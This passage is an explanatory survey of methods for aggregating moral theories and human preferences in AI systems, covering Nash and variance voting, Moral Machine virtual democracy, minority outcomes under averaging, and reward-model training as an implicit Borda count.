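Ecoffet and Lehman also considered picking a theory at random at every step, with probability equal to its credence. But if a theory with credence 0.001 favoured shutting down the internet for good, the agent would almost certainly do so given enough steps.

### Nash voting

Nash voting trains a separate neural network to vote on behalf of each theory. An episode runs as follows:

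1. Every network starts with the same budget.
2. At each time step, each network casts a vote for or against every available action. Votes can be any size, and a negative number counts against the action.
3. The algorithm multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and adds them up. The agent takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each network pays for the absolute size of its votes. If it overspends, the algorithm shrinks its votes to fit the remaining budget, and it has nothing left for the rest of the episode.

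Over many episodes, reinforcement learning adjusts each network to increase total choiceworthiness according to its own theory. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, where no network could get a better result for its theory by changing only its own votes. Counting the square of each vote against a network's voting budget would make this a form of quadratic voting, which economists generally prefer, but trying this made training much less stable.

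Nothing here requires the votes to match the theories' preferences. The networks learn whatever voting pattern works, and this leads to two problems.

The simplest experiment shows one of them. A trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track with one person by standing on a switch. Switching scores −1 under both utilitarianism and deontology, while doing nothing scores −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology. During training, X varied between 1 and 10. Under Nash voting, the agent followed the theory with the higher credence whatever X was, though one might expect it to need less credence in utilitarianism to switch when X is 10 than when X is barely above 1. Ecoffet and Lehman call this *stakes insensitivity*. It arose because each episode had only one decision, so a network gained nothing by saving any of its budget. When they put two trolley problems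 in each episode without refilling the budgets, the networks learned to use less of their budgets on the first problem if little was at stake in it, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to stakes.

Nash voting can also rule out compromise. In the double trolley problem, a trolley is heading towards X people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. Utilitarianism favours pushing the man, while deontology favours doing nothing. Diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise, but the agent never chose it, apart from minor artefacts.

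Suppose utilitarianism has credence 0.55, deontology has 0.45, and each has a budget of 1. The utilitarian network can put its whole budget on pushing, giving it a weighted vote of 0.55. If the deontological network puts its whole budget on diverting the trolley, that option gets only 0.45. If it votes against pushing, pushing still has 0.10 and the other options have nothing. Splitting its budget doesn't help either, so the theory with more credence always gets its favourite option.

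This depends on each network being trained against a known opponent. Ecoffet and Lehman also trained the networks against opponents chosen at random, including one with an artificial theory that rates diverting the trolley as the worst option. Those networks could not tailor their votes as precisely, and the agent sometimes compromised.

### Variance voting

People can hide their preferences when they vote, but an algorithm can read a theory's preferences directly from its Q function. Variance voting uses these values as the votes, after putting them on a common scale. If there are k actions, the average value of an action in state s according to theory i is

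μ_i(s) = (1/k) Σ_a Q_i(s, a)

The typical spread around that average is σ_i, where

σ_i² = E_s[(1/k) Σ_a (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))²]

The outer average, E_s, runs over the states that the agent visits. The agent then chooses

π(s) = argmax_a Σ_i C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε)

The instruction argmax_a means "take the action with the highest total". The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero when a theory assigns equal value to all actions in each state.

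The philosophical argument for dividing scores by their standard deviation concerned a single decision, so the average over states is new here. Ecoffet and Lehman justify it by deriving variance voting from a restricted form of Nash voting. Suppose each network can only shift and stretch its theory's Q values before casting them as votes, and each vote uses an amount of the network's budget equal to the vote's square. Shifting every vote in a state by the same amount never changes the winner, so the best shift is the one that uses the least budget, which centres the votes on zero. The best stretch then uses the whole budget. With equal budgets, every theory's votes end up with the same average square, which is what dividing by σ_i achieves. The proof assumes a fixed sequence of states, but in a real episode the votes influence which states come next.

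The double trolley problem with X = 5 shows how variance voting produces a compromise. As a single decision, the problem has only one state to average over. The utilitarian scores average about −2.67 and the deontological scores about −1.67, and both sets have a standard deviation of about 1.70.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
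| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.39 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.39 |

With equal credences, diverting the trolley wins easily, and it still wins as long as the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75. A Borda count with equal credences would again give a three-way tie. In the actual experiment, where X varied, the agent also diverted the trolley when the credences were fairly similar.

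### Learning from what the agent will really do

The agent still has to learn the Q functions. After each step, the training algorithm, *Variance-SARSA*, moves Q_i(s, a) towards the target

y_i = W_i(s, a, s′) + γ_i · Q_i(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. That is normally the winner of the next vote, apart from some random exploration early in training. A second set of networks learns the variances at the same time.

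The more familiar method, Q-learning, would use the best next action according to theory i instead of a′. This works when one theory is in charge, but here it causes an *illusion of control*. In another trolley world, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Lying is wrong according to deontology, though less wrong than pushing, and harmless according to utilitarianism. With Q-learning, the utilitarian estimate assumes that the push will follow, so utilitarianism votes heavily for the lie. It then loses the vote on pushing, so the agent lies but doesn't push, which is worse than doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism. Agents trained with Q-learning often did this. With Variance-SARSA, it happened only in rare cases, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to imperfect training.

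Once the variances settle, the procedure is equivalent to SARSA with a single reward, Σ w_i · W_i, where w_i is roughly C_i/σ_i. In effect, the vote sets exchange rates between the theories that apply everywhere.

A fixed exchange rate helps with the three proposals from the last section. Each was worth +1 on two theories and −10 on the third, and separate votes approved all three, causing a net loss on every theory. If an agent meets all three equally often, each theory has the same average variance and therefore the same weight. Each proposal then scores 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 before normalisation, so the agent rejects it.

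### Where the stakes come from

With two options in a single state, variance voting would be as insensitive to stakes as Nash voting. The average of two scores lies halfway between them and their standard deviation is half the gap, so normalisation always gives the better option +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap was one life or a thousand. In the simple trolley problem, the agent would switch whenever the credence in utilitarianism was above 0.50, for any X above 1.

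In the experiments, variance voting nevertheless responded to X, because σ_i averages the variance over many states. Suppose the agent faces only the choice at the switch, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10. The standard deviation is then about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to switch falls from about 0.84 when X = 2 to 0.57 when X = 5 and 0.37 when X = 10.

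This also means that the other cases in training affect how much a given case matters. If X ranged up to 100 instead of 10, the agent would need a credence of about 0.93 to switch at X = 5. The five people on the track would be in the same danger, but their case would count for less relative to the others. A designer who adds more extreme emergencies to the training set could therefore unintentionally weaken utilitarianism's influence on everyday decisions.

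Adding an option can have a similar effect. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" button that harms a large number of people. Utilitarianism scores it at −300 and deontology at −10, so neither theory would ever choose it. Here is what happens at X = 5, again treating the problem as a single state:

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Score for switching | −1 | −1 |
| Score for doing nothing | −5 | 0 |
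| Standard deviation without doomsday | 2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation with doomsday | 140 | 4.5 |
| Normalised gap between switching and doing nothing, without doomsday | 2 | 2 |
| The same gap with doomsday | 0.029 | 0.22 |

Nearly all of utilitarianism's influence now goes to opposing an option that can't win, so the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch rises from 0.50 to about 0.89. In the grid world, the button likewise changed the agent's choice from switching to doing nothing over a wide range of credences, although the agent never pressed it. Nash voting was unaffected because its networks gained nothing by using votes on an option that couldn't win.

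Removing any option that every theory rates below some other option would not fully solve the problem. As Ecoffet and Lehman point out, a third theory that favored doomsday would bring the button back, even with a tiny credence. They suspect that Arrow's theorem makes a complete solution impossible. Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition because it adds up the theories' values with positive weights, so it has to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem is about rankings and these votes use scores, but Sen's extension covers scores without a common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies independence but not Pareto.

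### What the experiments leave open

The experiments represent each ethical theory as a few numbers set by hand. The column labelled "deontology" contains −4 for pushing a man, which allows the theory to be included in the calculation, but many deontologists would deny that saving enough lives could outweigh the push. Ecoffet and Lehman fall back on the Borda count for theories that only rank options. They also acknowledge that a realistic agent would need classifiers to recognise morally relevant events such as bodily harm, a much bigger task than moving around a grid.

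Training was often unstable, especially with Nash voting. Each result comes from one run of 10 million steps, with a plot of the agent's decisions every 500,000 steps. When the plots didn't settle, the researchers chose the one they thought best represented the equilibrium. When they put two double trolley problems in each episode, Nash voting never settled, and they couldn't tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. They also didn't test whether the networks might learn to create emergencies for a rival theory to use up its budget.

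Variance voting was steadier, but the researchers constructed a case in which Variance-SARSA can never converge. Two theories with equal credence disagree about which path to take at a fork. Whichever path the agent takes, the later choices on it matter more to the theory that preferred that path. This raises that theory's average variance and shrinks its vote at the fork, so the agent switches to the other path, where the same thing happens to the other theory. Taking each path half the time would be stable, and the researchers outlined an algorithm that could learn to do this, but they did not test it.

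The agent also has no way to revise the credences from experience. The designer can change them without retraining, though, because the networks receive the credences as an input and are trained under many different combinations.

### Credences that depend on the context

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that a single credence per theory is too crude. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a room full of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient in another room. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict well. They therefore argue that the robot should give utilitarianism less weight when evaluating the insulin room, but not when evaluating the patient's room, where the consequences are clear.

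Each theory therefore gets a separate credence for each action. In one version, the robot multiplies the original credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose utilitarianism starts at 0.6 and deontology at 0.4, and the utilitarian forecast for the insulin room has a reliability of 0.1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, so the credences for that room become about 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient's room, they stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

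Strangely, this adjustment can make the robot choose an option that both theories score lower. Suppose the two theories are act utilitarianism, which scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and a two-level utilitarianism that uses rules where it has them and calculation otherwise, which scores them at 4 and 3. Both score the insulin higher. But the second theory's score for the patient comes from a simple rule about saving lives, so the robot's limited computing power makes only the other three scores unreliable. After the adjustment, the insulin gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the patient gets about 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.6, so the robot saves the patient.

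Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate the Pareto condition in this way, but they argue that these violations aren't a real problem. They compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a higher share of men than women overall, although each department admitted a higher share of women.

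That comparison seems to count against them. In the Berkeley case, the overall figures were misleading because women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into, and looking at each department corrected the mistake. By analogy, we should trust the individual theories, which both favour the insulin. The result also depends on each theory's zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, its preference for the insulin is just as strong, but the insulin now wins by 1 to 0. With one credence per theory, this shift could not change the decision. It is probably better to treat an unreliable forecast as uncertainty about the facts, and to adjust the forecast rather than the credence in utilitarianism.

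### Planning with several theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) combines moral theories without a vote. It ranks the theories instead of assigning them credences, and it resolves disagreements between theories of equal rank by argument. It assumes that the agent already knows the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities, so the agent can plan without trial and error.

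The method, called *hypothetical retrospection*, evaluates each possible outcome as it would look afterwards. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. The company would have reason to regret making the beauty product, because it missed the chance to save lives, but it would have no reason to regret research that failed, because the risk was worth taking at the time. More exactly, there is an objection to an outcome under a theory if, by that theory, another policy led to a better outcome and was also expected to do better. The planner multiplies the probability of each of a policy's outcomes by the number of objections to it, then adds up the results to get the policy's *non-acceptability*. It picks the policy with the lowest total.

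Kolker and colleagues tested this on a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance. With two equally ranked theories, one counting only Hal's welfare and the other only Carla's, the planner chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raised the figure to 0.237 but didn't change the choice. When Carla's welfare ranked first, the planner kept Hal at home, because any risk to her outweighed any benefit to him.

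This avoids the search for a common unit, and it can handle theories that consist of strict rules. But a strict ranking gives the top theory absolute priority even when very little is at stake for it, which resembles the fanaticism problem in expected choiceworthiness. Among theories of equal rank, the planner counts each theory's objections separately, so splitting one theory into two identical ones would double its influence, a problem that proportional say avoids. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend it only for small problems.

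### Language models

Nobody appears to have trained a language model with Nash voting or variance voting. Takeshita and colleagues came closest with their combined model, but it only made judgments. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models on utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics, but on one framework at a time. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) describes five copies of a language model, each fine-tuned to follow a different moral value. Another model learns to merge their answers to suit a given moral profile, without a voting rule to determine each value's share.

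In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) used a language model to supply moral judgments to a much smaller agent, which learned from them. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to assess each possible action under consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. The agent had already learned its basic task. It was then rewarded according to the combined scores and penalized for straying too far from what it had learned. In one task, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. In the other, a car should avoid collisions and rescue grandmothers stuck in traffic.

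They compared four ways of combining the scores, including a majority vote and a simple average. Their preferred method, which engineers use to merge readings from several sensors, did best on most of the moral goals. It gives less weight to a perspective that conflicts with the others. That makes sense for a faulty thermometer, because all the thermometers measure the same temperature. A moral view that disagrees with four others may be mistaken, but it may also be the only one that accounts for something important, and giving each view a proportional say would protect its influence.

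The language model also didn't represent the theories reliably. It sometimes identified that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong, but still recommended going right to get closer to the milk, even though another route was just as short. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to poor spatial reasoning, and the larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better.

To use variance voting on a language model directly, a developer would have to decide which answers to include when measuring the spread of each theory's scores. A model can give an enormous number of answers to any prompt, and many of them are terrible. Sampling a few answers per prompt would make the calculation manageable, but one appalling answer in the sample could act like the doomsday button. Normalising scores separately for each prompt would also hide how much more is at stake in some prompts than in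 others. Averaging the variance over all prompts would preserve those differences, but each theory's influence on, for example, a medical question would then depend partly on what else people had asked.

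## Models of people as voters: the Moral Machine system

Unlike ethical theories, people can judge the options for themselves, but a machine that must act in a fraction of a second can't stop to ask them. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggested describing moral dilemmas by their morally relevant features, asking people to judge a sample of them, and training a model of each person's values. The models could then vote on dilemmas that those people never saw.

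Conitzer and colleagues also mentioned two simpler options: using the values of one person or group, or using only the values that everyone shares. The first requires someone to choose whose values count, and the second gives no answer where people disagree. They argued that a vote might produce better moral judgments than any single voter, because one person's odd mistakes would have little effect on the total. That is plausible when mistakes differ from person to person, but a vote will preserve a prejudice that most voters share.

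### Four steps from survey to decision

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system of this kind from the full Moral Machine data. Kuilman and colleagues took their credences from the same online survey about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, visitors choose between two outcomes that kill different groups of characters. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person. They intended the system only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and where the law doesn't dictate what to do.

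The system works in four steps:

1. **Collection.** People compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome becomes a list of 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types (such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs), and how many there are in total.
2. **Learning.** A program fits a separate model to each person's answers. The model can score any outcome that the 23 features can describe.
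3. **Summarising.** The program combines the 1.3 million models into one.
4. **Aggregation.** When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the summary model to predict how voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

For the learning step, the researchers used the *Thurstone–Mosteller model*, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that how a person feels about an outcome x varies a little from moment to moment. The person's score for x is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance ½ and mean

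μ(x) = β · x

Here β is a list of weights, one for each feature, and β · x means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. When someone compares x with another outcome z, the model assumes that they pick whichever has the higher score at that moment. The difference between two independent draws has variance 1, so

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · x − β · z)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A gap of 1 predicts that the person will choose the higher-scoring outcome about 84% of the time.

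Suppose someone's weights are −0.5 for each death and +0.8 if the victims were crossing illegally. Killing two people who crossed legally then scores −1.0, and killing three who crossed illegally scores −1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7. The gap is 0.3, so the model predicts that this person would sacrifice the three about 62% of the time. The program chooses the weights that make each person's actual answers most probable. Because the score is a simple sum, it can't represent the view that crossing illegally matters for adults but not for children.

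The summarising step takes the average of everyone's weights:

β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

A car could not run more than a million models in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues combined them into one. They proved that, among all single models of this type, the one with average weights comes closest to the average of the voters' scores. They then used this model as a stand-in for the electorate. Each set of random draws from it produces a ranking, and the probability of a ranking is treated as the share of voters who hold it.

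### Why the voting rules agree

The system still needs a voting rule, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule makes no difference here. If the rankings come from a single Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the highest mean score wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because some voters moved it up. Nearly all common rules meet these conditions.

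The proof relies on a relation called *swap dominance*. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

Swap-dominance is a demanding condition. In the photograph example, 60% of voters ranked A over B over C, and 40% ranked B over C over A. A does not swap-dominate B, because nobody ranks A over C over B, while 40% hold the ranking with A and B exchanged. B does not swap-dominate A either, because nobody ranks B over A over C, while 60% rank A over B over C. Since neither option dominated the other, the rules could produce different winners. A won under plurality and Copeland, and B won under Borda.

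Rankings from a single Thurstone–Mosteller model can't produce this situation. Suppose option a has a mean score of 1, option b has a mean of 0, and both scores vary by the same amount. Drawing 1 for a and 0 for b is then more likely than drawing 0 for a and 1 for b. The same holds for any other pair of numbers when the higher one goes to a. Exchanging the two scores leaves those of all other options unchanged, so every ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped. Option a therefore swap-dominates b.

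Suppose that a voting rule picked b and not a. Take each ranking with a above b, find how many more supporters it has than its mirror image, and let those extra supporters exchange a and b. This moves b up and a down, so b should still win and a should still lose. But the new set of ballots is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must now pick a and not b. This is a contradiction, so any rule that picks b must also pick a.

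The system also avoids the problem with Borda in the hiring example, where the withdrawal of a losing candidate changed the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues showed that this can't happen under Borda or Copeland when the rankings come from a Thurstone–Mosteller model, because the winner is then always the option with the highest mean score, whatever else is available. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which concerns procedures that must accept every combination of rankings.

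In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extended the result to weaker kinds of dominance. Under one of these, a dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. They found that many rules still pick the same winner when the rankings come from a suitable model, and they suggest that a designer could justify an automated decision by citing the attractive properties of all the rules that support it.

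### What happens to the original electorate

That justification is weaker than it looks because the theorem applies to the rankings the summary model generates, not to the rankings of the 1.3 million people. The voting rules agree because the system averages the models before any vote.

The photograph example shows what can go missing. Suppose the models of the two groups give the options these mean scores:

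| | A: leave as it is | B: add a warning | C: remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The gaps within each group are so large compared with the random variation that the individual models almost always reproduce the original 60/40 profile. But B has the highest average, so it wins under every common rule once the models are combined. The summary model predicts that 84% of voters prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A to B. B may well be the better choice, but averaging hides that the original ballots produce different winners under different rules.

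Averaging also brings back the problem of scale. If we halve the minority's scores, A wins by 6 to 5. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, large weights mean that a person's choices are predictable, which isn't the same as caring a lot. Someone who answers consistently can therefore have more influence than someone who cares just as much but answers less consistently. The weights are also hard to estimate because, with 23 features and about 14 answers per person, many sets of weights will usually fit someone's answers equally well.

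### How accurate the system is

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, 10 features and five options, the learned models produced the right Borda winner 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time when each made 100. With 20 features, these figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The Moral Machine has slightly more features and far fewer comparisons per person, but it also has far more people, so some of the errors should cancel out.

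On the Moral Machine data, the researchers could test only the summarising step. They estimated the Borda winner across the individual models by sampling, then compared it with the summary model's choice. In 3,000 test cases, the two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

So in practice averaging seldom changed the result. But these figures don't show how often the system chooses what the voters would have chosen, because both sides of the comparison use the same learned models. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test cases. They point to later work in which Kim and colleagues predicted people's answers better by assuming that individual weights come from a common distribution, which lets each person's model learn from everyone's data. More data of this kind would not help if people's answers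 to moral surveys are unstable. Noothigattu and colleagues also question the features, which include the victims' gender and profession but not the probability or severity of injury.

### The minority's share of disputed cases

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how averaging people's weights affects a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, each with identical weights among its members, in which the minority makes up a share α below one half. They treated each group's weights as a vector of length 1, so that only its direction matters, and measured how often the decision matches the minority's preference when the groups disagree.

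A group prefers option y to option x if the difference y − x points within 90 degrees of the group's arrow. If the options are equally likely to differ in any direction, two groups whose arrows are φ degrees apart disagree in φ/180 of cases. At 90 degrees, for example, they disagree half the time.

The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. Call its angle from the majority's arrow ψ. The average then disagrees with the majority in a fraction ψ/180 of all cases, and in each of these it agrees with the minority. Dividing by the fraction of cases in dispute gives

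minority's share of disputed cases = (ψ/180) / (φ/180) = ψ/φ

To find ψ, place the majority's arrow along the horizontal axis. The weighted average then extends 1 − α + α cos φ horizontally and α sin φ vertically, so

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

For a 30% minority at 90 degrees, tan ψ = 0.3/0.7, so ψ is about 23.2 degrees and the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of disputes. At 150 degrees, tan ψ is about 0.15/0.44 and ψ is about 18.8 degrees, so the minority's share falls to 18.8/150, or about 12.5%.

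| Angle between groups (φ) | Cases in dispute | Angle from majority to average (ψ) | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |

The minority gets nearly its proportional share when the groups almost agree, and much less when they are far apart, because opposing weights cancel out. When the groups' arrows are 180 degrees apart, the average points in the same direction as the majority's arrow, and the minority loses every dispute.

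Whether this is unfair depends on what we compare it with. Averaging gives the minority more than a separate majority vote on each pair of options, which would give it nothing. The accuracy figures measure how often the average matches the Borda winner. With two options, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, so in this two-group population the average can score perfectly only if the minority never wins. A system with perfect accuracy therefore can't give the minority a proportional share.

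If two groups with preferences at right angles each voted consistently, a 30% minority would cause a mismatch in about 13% of two-option cases. The Moral Machine figure was 1.8%. This suggests the learned models didn't divide into two blocs that were both consistent and far apart, although the formula assumes that dilemmas vary equally in every direction, and the Moral Machine's don't. Feffer and colleagues chose uniform groups for simplicity and expect similar problems in more realistic populations, but they didn't measure the effect on the real data.

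### Strategic reports and two alternatives

The minority does even worse if people misreport their values to influence the average. Feffer and colleagues modelled this as a game in which each group can report any arrow of length 1 and wants the average to point as close as possible to its true arrow.

Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly where it wants. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of voters. For a 30% minority, that is about 25.4 degrees.

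If the groups are 90 degrees apart and everyone is honest, the minority wins 26% of disputes. But the majority can report an arrow 25.4 degrees away from its true one, on the side opposite the minority. An honest report from the minority then pulls the average back to the majority's true position, and the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't do better by changing its report, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

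The majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium where each group settles on one report. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population. For a 30% minority, the limit is about 154.6°. At larger angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the direction of the average and the size of each group.

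Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to vote strategically, since the site's purpose was to study how people judge such cases. They might have a reason if they knew that their answers would control real cars. It is hard to remove every opportunity for strategic voting, because a general theorem shows that nearly all voting rules can reward it. Feffer and colleagues consider two ways to reduce it, both with serious drawbacks.

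One is to use medians. A *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each weight separately, so a single person can't gain by exaggerating, although a group acting together still might. In the two-group population, however, the middle value always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. That is worse for the minority than honest averaging. The *geometric median* picks the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, but it doesn't generally stop one person from manipulating the result.

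The other is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, since a false report matters only if the liar is picked, and then it gives them a worse result. The minority also wins its proportional share of disputes on average, which is 30% in the example. The drawback is that chance decides whose preferences count and everyone else's are ignored, which is hard to accept for life-and-death decisions.

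How often the lottery takes place also matters. A single draw for all cars would give one person control over every crash. A new draw for each crash could make two cars act differently in identical situations, and the lottery would eventually pick someone with extreme views. Ecoffet and Lehman rejected random choice among ethical theories for a similar reason. Random dictatorship also cannot find a compromise that is everyone's second choice. Feffer and colleagues conclude that better voting rules alone won't be enough, and that people with conflicting values also need opportunities to discuss them.

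### Kidney exchange and food donation

Two related systems handle individual differences in opposite ways. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) pooled everyone's survey answers from the start. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics should affect a patient's priority. They then described eight imaginary patients by age, past drinking and general health, and asked 289 other people to choose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

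Freedman and colleagues fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to all 8,092 answers, much as developers fit a reward model in RLHF. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problems got a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission got about 0.24. They warn that this doesn't make the first patient four times as important to save. The scores measure how reliably people chose one patient over another, and almost everyone can choose the same patient even when the difference in importance is small.

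The algorithm used the scores only to break ties between plans that saved the same number of patients, so it didn't rely on the size of the scores. In simulations of five years of matching, the share of patients matched stayed at about 62%, but the highest-scoring type of patient got a kidney nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order made very little difference. The scores mainly affected patients with hard-to-match blood types. Freedman and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

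In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept the individual models and used them as voters. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that matches surplus food with organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations to design an algorithm that would balance need against driving distance.

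Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients to train a model, and many later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain it. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen people chose between their own rules and the model trained on their comparisons, and ten preferred the trained model. One man chose his own rule although it predicted only 76% of his answers to new questions, compared with 90% for the trained model. He thought that policy should follow principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

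For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues chose Borda because it is fairly simple and tolerates errors in the estimated preferences. All but one participant wanted different groups to have different voting power. The weights they proposed averaged 46% for the nonprofit's staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. The system shows a staff member the top twelve organisations, with their Borda scores and how each group ranked them, and the staff member makes the final decision.

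Using a separate model for each person avoids the main problem with the Moral Machine system because it preserves the differences between people until the vote. The approach is feasible because there are only a few voters and the program can take five seconds to make a recommendation. In *WeBuildAI*, the trained models predicted between 56% and 94% of each person's choices on 50 new comparisons, averaging about 83%. On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient.

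The people who eat the food had no models of their own, partly because the nonprofit didn't have their contact details, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. By contrast, the three participating employees of the nonprofit each had about 15 votes out of 100.

Ariel Procaccia, who worked on both the Moral Machine and food donation systems, still teaches the approach at Harvard under the name "virtual democracy". His lecture *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026) uses food donation as its main example and divides the method into data collection, learning and aggregation, with no separate step for averaging the voters into one.

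## Annotators as voters: the rule hidden in preference training

The designers of a virtual democracy knowingly hold a vote and choose the voting rule. Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually don't choose one. They pool the annotators' comparisons and fit one reward model to them, as Freedman and colleagues did for kidney patients. Under idealised conditions, though, the result is a Borda count with the annotators as voters.

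### From the loss function to the Borda count

Take one prompt and a fixed set of candidate answers. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Training looks for the rewards r that minimise the loss

L(r) = −Σ P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to a preference that many annotators hold. Assume that each answer can have any score, independently of the others, and that the developer knows every vote share exactly. The proof then takes four steps.

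1. Write d for the gap r(y) − r(z). The pair y and z adds −P(y, z) log σ(d) − (1 − P(y, z)) log σ(−d) to the loss, and the slope of this expression in d is σ(d) − P(y, z). A wider gap therefore lowers the loss as long as the model predicts fewer votes for y than y really gets.
2. Raising r(y) widens the gap between y and every other answer at once. At the minimum, the slopes from all these pairs add up to zero, so Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z), where both sums run over the other answers z. In other words, the vote shares that the model predicts for y have the same total as the real ones.
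3. The right-hand side is y's Borda score per voter, because an option's Borda score is the sum of its vote shares against each rival.
4. Add ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. The left-hand side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) runs over all the answers, including y. This function is the same for every answer and always increases with t. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

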